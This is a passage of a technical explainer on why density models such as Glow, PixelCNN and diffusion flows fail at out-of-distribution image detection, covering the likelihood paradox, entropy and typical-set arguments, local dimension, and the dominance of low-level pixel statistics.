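# Why density-based out-of-distribution detection relies on low-level features, and whether supervision fixes it

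## Density models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A neural network image classifier assigns a class to every image, including images unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). A system with a working detector can withhold its answer on an unfamiliar medical scan and pass the case to a doctor.

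One way to build the detector is to use a density model, which assigns every possible input x a probability density p(x). Training raises the density of the training examples. The idea of using such a model to check another network's inputs dates back to at least 1994, when Bishop, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, linked the reliability of a network's outputs to the novelty of its inputs. Bishop tested a numerical measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

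### The detection rule

A density-based detector fits p(x) to the training data and rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold τ. Practitioners usually set τ so that 95% of ID images held back from training score above it, which means the detector raises a false alarm on about 5% of ID inputs. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that ID data are enough to control the false alarm rate. However, ID data alone give no control over how many OOD inputs the detector accepts.

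A density-based detector accepts inputs from the region where density is high. Many regions of image space contain 95% of the ID probability, and Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define the high-density region as the smallest of them by volume. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over the space, no other region with the same false-alarm rate would accept fewer of them. But real OOD images are concentrated in small parts of the space, as photographs of house numbers are, and the rule offers no protection if density is high there. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace the rule to the intuition that anomalies should have a low p(x) because they are "unlikely" and statisticians call p(x) a "likelihood".

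It was still reasonable to hope that density models could detect unfamiliar inputs. They need only the ordinary training images, whereas a detector that learns to separate ID from OOD examples also needs OOD examples. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, note that collecting enough kinds of OOD examples is often impractical. A density must also integrate to one, so no model can raise it everywhere at once. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) explain this argument in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* before showing its limits.

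### How each kind of model produces a score

A normalizing flow passes an image x through a chain of invertible layers, together a function f, and arrives at a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training pushes these vectors towards a simple distribution p_Z, normally a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact log-likelihood of the image:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

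The determinant measures how much f stretches a small volume around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = 2x doubles every length. The Gaussian has density 0.40 at zero, so x has density 0.80 at zero, because the same probability is packed into half the space. RealNVP and Glow, the two flows that most of the OOD literature studies, use coupling layers, which make this determinant quick to compute.

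Autoregressive models put the pixels in a fixed order and predict each from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, and it is again exact. PixelCNN is the standard example.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate an image by drawing a short code z from a simple distribution and decoding it into pixels. The likelihood of an image is an integral over every code that might have produced it, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, which is intractable for a neural decoder. VAEs therefore use a second network, the encoder, to find plausible codes for a given image, and compute a lower bound on log p(x) from them. Detectors use this bound, or a tighter estimate, as the score.

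An energy-based model (EBM) drops the restrictions on architecture. Any network that turns an image into a single number E(x), the energy, defines a density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images. Computing Z is infeasible for any realistic network, which complicates training. Detection doesn't require Z. Because Z is the same for every image, ranking images by −E(x) also ranks them by density.

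Diffusion models are trained to remove varying amounts of Gaussian noise from images. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. One can run a deterministic version of this process backwards, from an image to a noise vector, by solving a differential equation. This makes the model a continuous flow with its own change-of-variables formula, in which the expansion and contraction accumulated along the path replace the determinant. Bomatter and colleagues compute likelihoods this way, using a type of network common in diffusion models. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies the same score and low-likelihood rule to recordings of brain activity. Instead of the likelihood, other detectors use the network's error in denoising the input, or statistics gathered along the path.

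Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension so they can compare them across image sizes. This is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more likely image. A model that spread its density evenly over the 256 levels of each pixel value would score 8.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An image can differ from the training data in content or appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Semantic shift introduces new content, such as a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle class. Covariate shift changes the appearance but not the class, as when a system trained on daytime images is used at night.

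Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining classifiers into one detector, counts a known class in odd lighting or style as ID because a good classifier should handle it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests its detector on both kinds of shift and counts flagging either one as correct. A score that reacts strongly to noise and style therefore raises false alarms under the first convention but succeeds under the second.

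The same two axes separate near from far OOD data. *COOkeD* uses "near OOD" for images that come from new classes but look much like the training images, and "far OOD" for images that also differ a good deal in appearance. Far OOD images are easier to detect, apparently because their low-level features differ too. These are local properties such as smoothness, texture, colour and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. A detector can therefore score highly on far OOD data without using semantic features, the ones that tell what an image shows. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that methods meant to detect new classes had been relying mostly on covariate shift, and that a simple probabilistic model of low-level feature statistics detected this shift almost perfectly.

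Some methods judge a batch of images together instead of one at a time, which is easier because averages over a batch fluctuate less than single scores. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this setting. But real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are all ID or all OOD, as Kirichenko and colleagues observe, so detection on single inputs is more useful.

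### Datasets and measures

Six small image collections carry most of the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs in 10 classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar photographs in 100 other classes | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | House-number digits cropped from Google Street View | 32 × 32, colour |
| CelebA | Over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces | shrunk to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64, colour |
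| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey |

Experiments train a model on one dataset and treat another as out-of-distribution (OOD). The usual near pair is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and the usual far pair is CIFAR-10 against SVHN. How the images are prepared can greatly affect the results. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier diffusion-based detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 99.9% when its makers enlarged the lower-resolution images. The AUROC fell to 50.2% when they shrank the higher-resolution images instead, because the detector had been relying on blur.

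To illustrate AUROC and two companion measures, suppose a detector gives 20 ID images the familiarity scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 and four OOD images the scores 0.5, 1.5, 5.5 and 12.5.

AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. The ID image scores higher in 62 of the 80 pairs here, so AUROC is 77.5%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs.

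FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting 19 of the 20 ID images means rejecting only the one with score 1. Two of the four OOD images, with scores 5.5 and 12.5, are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 50%. Some papers reverse the definition. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) sets the threshold to flag 95% of the shifted inputs and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. With only four OOD images, the threshold has to flag all four. It then also flags 12 of the 20 ID images, which gives an FPR95 of 60% on the same scores.

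AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures what share of the flagged images are OOD, averaged over the thresholds at which each OOD image is first flagged. When the images are ranked from least to most familiar, these shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/8 and 4/16, which average 57%. Chance level is the share of OOD images in the whole test, here 4 in 24, or 17%. If five OOD images had each of those scores instead of one, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AUC-PR would rise to 82% and its chance level to 50%. AUC-PR figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if their tests contain the same share of OOD images.

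### The reversed ranking

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put the rule to the test on modern models. They trained a reduced version of Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, then scored test images from the same dataset and from one the model had never seen. They also scored images of a single constant value and images of random noise. The averages, in bits per dimension, were these:

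| Glow trained on | ID test images | Unfamiliar dataset | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, which includes dogs and trucks, assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, by about one bit per dimension. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical SVHN image receives a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The model gave random noise a very low likelihood, but it gave a blank image a higher likelihood than images from any of the real datasets.

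The reversal also occurred in other pairs. Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher likelihood to SVHN and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on the two pairs in the table, so the exactness of the flow's likelihood was not the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that the whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted upward, so a few outliers did not drive the averages. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result, and the order was wrong throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. They suggested that the models were capturing low-level statistics instead of semantics.

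The detector works when the datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. Any explanation has to account for this asymmetry. A general inability to tell photographs from house numbers can't, because it would make the detector fail in both directions.

The SVHN-trained model assigns SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, against 2.389 from the CIFAR-10 model. As expected, training on house numbers makes house numbers more likely, by about a third of a bit per dimension. The gap between the two datasets under the CIFAR-10 model is more than three times as large, so the score depends less on the training data than on the images being scored.

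The problem persists in newer architectures. With a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 10.5% against SVHN, compared with 98.0% when they trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10. Their model trained on CelebA reached 17.9% against SVHN but 72.8% against CIFAR-10. The literature now calls this the likelihood paradox. Part of the explanation is theoretical, since even an error-free density model need not give unfamiliar inputs low density.

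### Where class labels can enter

None of these models used class labels. When a density model screens inputs for a classifier, however, the labels already exist, because the classifier needed them for training. They give the ID class of each training image and, unlike labels that mark some inputs as anomalous, don't require OOD examples.

Labels can be used in the training loss, so that one network learns both to classify and to model density. The joint energy model (JEM), for example, is a classifier whose class scores also define an energy. Labels can also be used to define a separate density p(x | y) for each class y; a detector can then score an image by its best-fitting class or by a weighted sum over all classes. Or they can be used to train an encoder, a network that turns the image into a vector, its representation, before density estimation starts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection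 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the encoder is a trained classifier without its last layer, and the density is a set of Gaussians fitted to its vectors, one for each class. The score is the distance from the image's vector to the nearest class centre, scaled by how much the vectors vary in each direction.

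## Why a good density model need not give unfamiliar inputs low density

A model can fit its training data well, in some cases perfectly, and still give high density to inputs from outside the training distribution. Several arguments reach this conclusion without assuming anything about the network. Some show only that unfamiliar inputs can get higher density than familiar ones. Others predict which dataset will get higher density, and here researchers disagree about whether the problem is the model or the rule of rejecting low-density inputs.

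### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to fit a density model, raises the average log-density of the training images. Other images affect training only because total probability must equal one, and that constraint is weak. Kirichenko and colleagues consider any bounded density p, a finite training set, and a finite set of points outside it. They prove that for any number c, however large, there is another density p′ that equals p at every training point and is at least c at every outside point. The two densities therefore give the training data the same likelihood.

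The proof moves probability from one place to another:

1. Draw a small ball around each training point. As the balls shrink, their volume goes to zero, and because p is bounded, so does the probability inside them. Choose a radius at which they hold at most half of the total.
2. Leave p unchanged inside these balls and set the density to zero everywhere else. This frees at least half of the probability.
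3. Spread the freed probability over tiny balls around the outside points. If those balls have total volume V, the density inside them is at least 1/(2V), which reaches c once V is no larger than 1/(2c).

The p′ in this proof gives zero density to almost everything, including ID images held back from training, so a check on test data would expose it. A milder construction passes that check. Let p′ = (1 − ε)p + εs, where s is a density concentrated around the unfamiliar inputs and ε is one in a million. The log-density of an ID image then falls by at most a millionth of a nat (the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), whether or not it was in the training set, so no realistic amount of ID data would distinguish p′ from p. But s can be arbitrarily narrow, so p′ can give the unfamiliar inputs arbitrarily high density.

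The training data don't determine how much density a flow gives unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the result to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to arrive at some solutions and not others. They also checked that flows can give unfamiliar inputs low density. When they trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in the pair was chosen to have the higher likelihood. Ordinary training uses only the first dataset and doesn't find these solutions.

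### Density depends on the coordinates

By the change-of-variables formula, re-encoding every image with an invertible function f divides its density by |det ∂f/∂x|.

Suppose pixel brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and someone stores √x instead, which is roughly what image files do. The pictures stay the same, but the density of each pixel value is multiplied by 2√x, which is 0.2 at a brightness of 0.01 and 2 at a brightness of 1. Across 3,072 pixel values, this raises the density of a white image relative to an almost black one by a factor of 10³⁰⁷². For comparison, the densities of SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow differed by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

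Le Lan and Dinh prove that invertibly re-encoding the data can produce any density ranking. For a strictly positive density and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, they construct an invertible re-encoding in which each point's density equals its score. The re-encoding changes only one coordinate, stretching it where density should fall and compressing it where density should rise. A constant score gives every image the same density. Another score can give OOD images higher density than ID images, even though the density model matches the data distribution exactly in both encodings.

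They also give an example of a picture in ordinary RGB values. Almost all its pixels are shades of black, and about one in 1,000 is white. The blacks occupy 1,000 times as much of colour space as the whites, so the two have the same density. A particular dark grey, which makes up one pixel in 10,000, has a lower density than either. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but the density rule rejects only the dark grey.

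The amount of detail in the description matters similarly. Li and colleagues imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will give a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. The dog will therefore score as more anomalous, which doesn't help detect other animals.

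This argument shows that unfamiliar inputs need not get low density, but it doesn't predict that they will get higher density than familiar ones. Practitioners nearly always use plain pixel values, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely re-encode inputs to mislead a detector. Their construction also doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs, because relabelling discrete images leaves their probabilities unchanged. Yet PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, also gives SVHN images higher probability than CIFAR-10 images.

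### The ratio that a detector needs

If OOD inputs have density p(x | OOD), the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) is the same in all coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD equal this ratio times the prior odds. Thresholding p(x) alone amounts to treating p(x | OOD) as constant, and it is optimal when OOD inputs are in fact evenly spread.

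Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional example. ID inputs come from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The true ID density ranks inputs by their closeness to zero, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although an OOD input is far more likely to be near 2. Its AUROC is 85.5%. The density ratio ranks inputs by how low they are and reaches 92.1%, the best any score can do here. Replacing the true density with the wrong model N(−2, 1) lowers the average log-likelihood on ID data by 2 nats but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, to one decimal place. Moving the model's mean further towards minus infinity continues to improve detection slightly, while the fit worsens without limit.

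The same tension appears in trained models. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to an image classifier's ImageNet representations. As they degraded the fitted covariance, the in-distribution likelihood fell and detection steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data. The worst-fitting flows detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit came with a lower AUROC.

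Using the ratio requires specifying what OOD inputs look like. Density models were appealing because they were supposed to make this unnecessary.

### Low entropy raises the average score

None of this accounts for the asymmetry in the experiments, where the simpler dataset scores higher whichever of the two the model was trained on. An identity from information theory does better. Let q be the distribution of OOD inputs and p the model's density. For any x,

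log p(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x)/p(x)]

Averaging over inputs drawn from q gives

E_q[log p] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of q, the average of −log q(x). It is larger when q spreads its probability more widely. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [q(x)/p(x)]. It measures how badly p describes data from q, and is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

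Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply the identity to both datasets. If p* is the true ID distribution, ID inputs score −H(p*) − KL(p*‖p) on average. OOD inputs score higher on average whenever H(q) + KL(q‖p) is smaller than H(p*) + KL(p*‖p). A perfect model makes KL(p*‖p) zero but does not change the entropies. If q has much lower entropy than p*, OOD inputs can still score higher on average despite their divergence from the model.

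Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and OOD inputs come from N(0, 0.25 I), which has half the standard deviation in every direction. Suppose also that the model matches the ID distribution exactly. The ID entropy is 4,359 nats and the OOD entropy is 2,230 nats, a difference of 2,129. After subtracting the divergence of 977, the average log-density under the model is 1,152 nats higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. The table also shows the reverse case, where the ID data come from the narrower Gaussian.

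| ID data, perfectly modelled | OOD data | Mean ID log-density | Mean OOD log-density | OOD minus ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, I) | N(0, 0.25 I) | −4,359 | −3,207 | +1,152 |
| N(0, 0.25 I) | N(0, I) | −2,230 | −6,838 | −4,608 |

The ID scores have a standard deviation of 39 nats, so an advantage of 1,152 nats is about 29 standard deviations. That is 0.54 bits per dimension, about half the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10. When the ID and OOD data are swapped, the detector works perfectly. If the OOD data have at least as much entropy as the ID data, as they do here, neither term of the identity can favor them, so a perfect model can't give them a higher average score.

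A higher average score for OOD inputs doesn't by itself mean that most of them score higher than most ID inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. If the score of a random OOD input minus that of a random ID input has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the OOD input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the first row of the table, this probability is at least 99.8%.

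The identity is always true, but what it implies for real images depends on the sizes of its terms, which are unknown. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer from the images' appearance that CIFAR-10 has more entropy than SVHN. They didn't measure it, because entropy is very hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They note that the theory fits the high likelihood of constant images, since a collection of such images has very little entropy. The identity gives a second reason to prefer likelihood ratios. If r is the density of a reference model, the average of log [p(x)/r(x)] over OOD inputs is KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p), because the entropy terms cancel.

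### Dense regions that hold almost no probability

A model that gives house numbers such high density never generates any, and the Gaussian example shows how both can be true. The density of N(0, I) is highest at the origin, but the squared distance of a draw from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each averaging 1. Nearly all draws therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. The example's OOD inputs lie at about half that distance, 27.7, where the density is higher but draws almost never land.

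The density at distance 27.7 is e^1152 times as high as at 55.4. But halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, or about e^2129. The smaller volume far outweighs the higher density, so the chance that an ID draw lands in the inner ball is less than e^−977, or about one in 10^424. The OOD inputs therefore lie in a region where the density is very high but ID draws almost never fall.

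In information theory, the region where nearly all of a distribution's samples fall is called its typical set. For a sequence of independent draws, the typical set contains the sequences whose average −log p is within a small margin of the entropy. One vector from N(0, I) is a sequence of 3,072 independent draws from N(0, 1), so the definition applies exactly, and its typical set is the thin shell at radius 55.4. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not coincide. On this view, a failed likelihood test need not mean that the model is bad. The remedy is to reject inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low, which works in both rows of the table.

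A test of this kind compares scores with the entropy of the ID data and ignores the entropy of the incoming data, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn that very different inputs can pass if their likelihoods happen to match. We can easily construct such inputs by rotating each draw from N(0, I) onto a single fixed line while keeping its distance from the origin. Every input is then a rescaled copy of one pattern, but the log-densities have exactly the same distribution as before, so any test based on them does no better than chance. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that, under a mild condition, every single-input test does no better than chance on some OOD distributions.

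What counts as typical also depends on the property measured. Li and colleagues observe that the origin is highly atypical of N(0, I) by its length but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates, both of which are zero. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical length, 55.4, but its coordinates average 1, whereas those of ID draws average within a few hundredths of zero. Changing coordinates causes problems here too. Le Lan and Dinh construct re-encodings that swap the status of one ID point and one OOD point while leaving the overall distribution, and so its entropy, unchanged.

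### Is the true density high, or only the model's?

In the Gaussian example, OOD inputs lie where the true ID density is high. Zhang and colleagues argue that real images are not like this. They would not expect any number of samples from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 to include a house number. The true density at house numbers should then be zero, and a perfect model would detect SVHN without error. They attribute SVHN's high likelihoods to estimation error rather than to the typical set.

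Zhang and colleagues support this by describing what would follow if the two distributions overlapped. No test could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could outperform the true density, as N(−2, 1) did above. They find these consequences implausible, but the consequences may be harmless. For example, N(0, I) and N(0, 0.25 I) overlap everywhere, yet an ideal test would confuse them less than once in 10^100 inputs.

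Their argument about what CIFAR-10 could contain is harder to dismiss. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the datasets don't overlap, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence KL(q‖p) and an average OOD score of minus infinity. Since nobody observes this, they accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, so we shouldn't assume the datasets are separate.

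Overlap of that kind is not enough to defend the typical-set account. If the OOD Gaussian is centred at 10 in every coordinate, it still formally overlaps with N(0, I), but a perfect model scores its samples about 152,000 nats below the ID data. Whether a good model of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers low density depends on the true density of CIFAR-10 at those images, which no one has a way to measure.

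An estimation error can reverse the ranking of ID and OOD data yet be too small for a model's makers to notice from its samples or held-out likelihood. Mixing one part in a billion of the shifted Gaussian into the perfect model of N(0, I) lowers the log-density of the ID data by a billionth of a nat. It raises the average log-density of the OOD data to −2,250, more than 2,100 nats above that of the ID data. Only one generated sample in a billion would look wrong. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that a model with good samples and good held-out likelihood can fail at OOD detection.

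### Local dimension

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, and ask how a model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign high density to SVHN's house numbers without generating them. They explain this using local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move while remaining plausible data. A circle drawn on a plane has local dimension 1, although each of its points has two coordinates. The probability in a small ball of radius R grows roughly as R to the power of the local dimension, so a region where the dimension is low can have high density but contain little probability.

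They illustrate this with a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The ID part is a flat disc, with width σ in two directions and a very small thickness ε in the third. The OOD part is a needle, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two. It has a tiny share δ of the probability. Density is probability divided by volume, so the needle is denser than the disc by a factor of about δσ/ε. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in a billion, the needle is 1,000 times as dense, even though only one sample in a million comes from it.

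This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the OOD data had more dimensions than the ID data, high density across them would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images, which it doesn't. Only data of lower dimension can have high density and still hold almost no probability. Estimates from trained models support this. In a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST images had higher likelihoods and lower local dimensions than the FashionMNIST images. The evidence is weaker for diffusion models, because the estimator's values differ greatly from those of established methods and only its rankings are useful.

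Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause because flows and diffusion models usually assigned lower likelihoods to their own generated images than to OOD images. A model is by definition the true distribution of the images it generates, so estimation error can't explain why likelihood fails to distinguish those images from SVHN. Real models can therefore assign high density to regions with negligible probability.

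The same observation is also evidence that the models fit the data imperfectly. Generated images scored well below real ID images too, even for models trained on MNIST, whereas a perfect model would score the two alike. By the entropy identity, a model that scores its own samples lower than real data has more entropy than the data, so it spreads its probability too widely. Kamkari and colleagues leave this gap as an open question. Their account also requires the model to differ from the true density in the thin region where the OOD data lie, so their dispute with Zhang and colleagues is mostly about what to call an error that involves almost no probability.

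### Why smooth images?

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy directly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, since noise raises entropy. The AUROC climbed from very low values to nearly 100% once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels. They also prove that the average ID score exceeds the average score of the noisy OOD data by at least

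(d/2) · log(e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p*) − KL(p*‖p)

where d is the number of dimensions and σ² the variance of the noise. This bound rises as the noise gets stronger.

In the Gaussian example, the bound crosses zero at σ² = 0.75. At that point the noise has turned N(0, 0.25 I) into N(0, I), the ID distribution, and stronger noise makes the OOD inputs noisier than the ID inputs. The added noise corrects the ranking, regardless of the inputs' content. The experiment also doesn't isolate entropy, because noise changes the divergence KL(q‖p) too. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their bound does not control this term.

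In a second experiment, Kim and Yoon replaced each test image with pure noise, which they made stronger the less the image resembled the training data according to a separate pretrained network. The flow then scored 99.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The resemblance measure alone scored 99.5%, so all the information about content came from the pretrained network, and the flow only ranked noise by its strength. They conclude that entropy dominates flow likelihoods and semantic content does not, though the evidence that semantic content doesn't dominate is stronger than the evidence that entropy does.

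Entropy can't be the whole explanation, because it is a property of a dataset and a detector scores single images. If we make one dataset of near-copies of a blank image by changing each pixel very slightly, and another from an image of random noise in the same way, the two datasets have the same entropy and local dimension. Yet the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave constant images a far higher likelihood than random noise. The whole difference comes from the divergence term, which depends on where in image space the model places its density.

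None of the general arguments predicts which unfamiliar inputs will get high density. The proposition of Kirichenko and colleagues allows high density at any set of points, and a low-dimensional region of high density could lie anywhere. Kamkari and colleagues admit that it would look like an "unbelievable coincidence" for such regions to pass through real OOD images. For flows, they cite evidence that the architecture relies on correlations between neighbouring pixels, and they suppose that other models behave similarly. Explaining why models trained on photographs give high density to smooth images in particular requires looking at pixels and networks.

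## How local pixel statistics dominate the likelihood of an image

In most photographs, most pixels are close in brightness and colour to their neighbours. A density model learns this regularity from any set of photographs, and can then give a high likelihood to a smooth image, whatever it shows. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister et al., 2020) measured how much of Glow's likelihood such local regularities explain.

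### A score built from pixel differences

They started with a feature too simple to represent an object: the value of a pixel minus the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They turned it into a score in three steps:

1. Compute this difference at every pixel in a dataset and sort the results into a histogram with 100 equal bins.
2. For each pixel of a new image, look up how common its difference is in the histogram.
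3. Take the logarithms of these frequencies and add them up over the image.

The result is only a pseudo-likelihood, because neighbouring pixels help predict each other and the same information counts more than once. Even so, its rank correlation with Glow's likelihood on SVHN and CIFAR-10 images was above 0.83, whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or Tiny Images, a large collection of small, varied pictures. (A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.)

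The histograms of all three datasets peak at zero, and SVHN has the highest peak because its images are the smoothest. A simplified model shows how this can produce the one-sided failure. Suppose the differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, and that their average size is 10 brightness levels in CIFAR-10 and 5 in SVHN. A model fitted to differences of average size b gives a difference d the log-density

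−log(2b) − |d|/b

On average, the CIFAR-10 model (b = 10) scores SVHN pixels 0.5 nats (0.7 bits) higher than CIFAR-10 pixels, and the SVHN model (b = 5) scores CIFAR-10 pixels 1 nat (1.4 bits) lower than SVHN pixels. Both models rank images of the same size identically, because for any b the ranking depends only on the average size of an image's differences.

### Models that rank images alike

Trained networks come close to this. Schirrmeister and colleagues cut each 32 × 32 image into 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, trained a small Glow on the patches and added up the patch log-likelihoods. Shuffling the patches would leave this sum unchanged, even though it would make most pictures unrecognisable. The sum's rank correlation with the likelihood from a full Glow was above 0.95.

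The training data made little difference to how the models ranked images by likelihood. When separate Glows were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, the rank correlation between their likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair of models. For models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST, it was 0.85. A Glow trained on a million Tiny Images fitted CIFAR-10 about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10, at 3.41 bits per dimension against 3.40.

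If two models rank images identically, exchanging the ID and OOD datasets turns an AUROC of A into 100% − A, so the AUROCs for the two directions add up to 100%. A sum above 100% reflects what each model learned from its own training data, and two perfect detectors would reach 200%.

| Model | Datasets | AUROC, trained on the first | AUROC, trained on the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 8.8% | 98.3% | 107.1% |
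| Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, SVHN | 10.3% | 97.9% | 108.2% |
| Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 49.2% | 100.9% |
| Continuous flow (Bomatter and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 10.5% | 98.0% | 108.5% |

The Glows in this table started from weights trained on Tiny Images, which may have made them more alike. But the continuous flows were trained separately on each dataset and give nearly the same sum. The detector trained on SVHN therefore works very well, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 fails, mostly because both assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs.

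### File size and background pixels

Likelihood also measures how well an image compresses. An ideal coder can use a density model over discrete pixel values to store an image in about −log₂ p(x) bits. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) points out that a PixelCNN trained on one dataset may therefore compress another dataset better than its own.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared the likelihoods of images with their file sizes after lossless compression. They used 12 datasets, including single-colour images and random noise. For Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 after training on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 after training on FashionMNIST.

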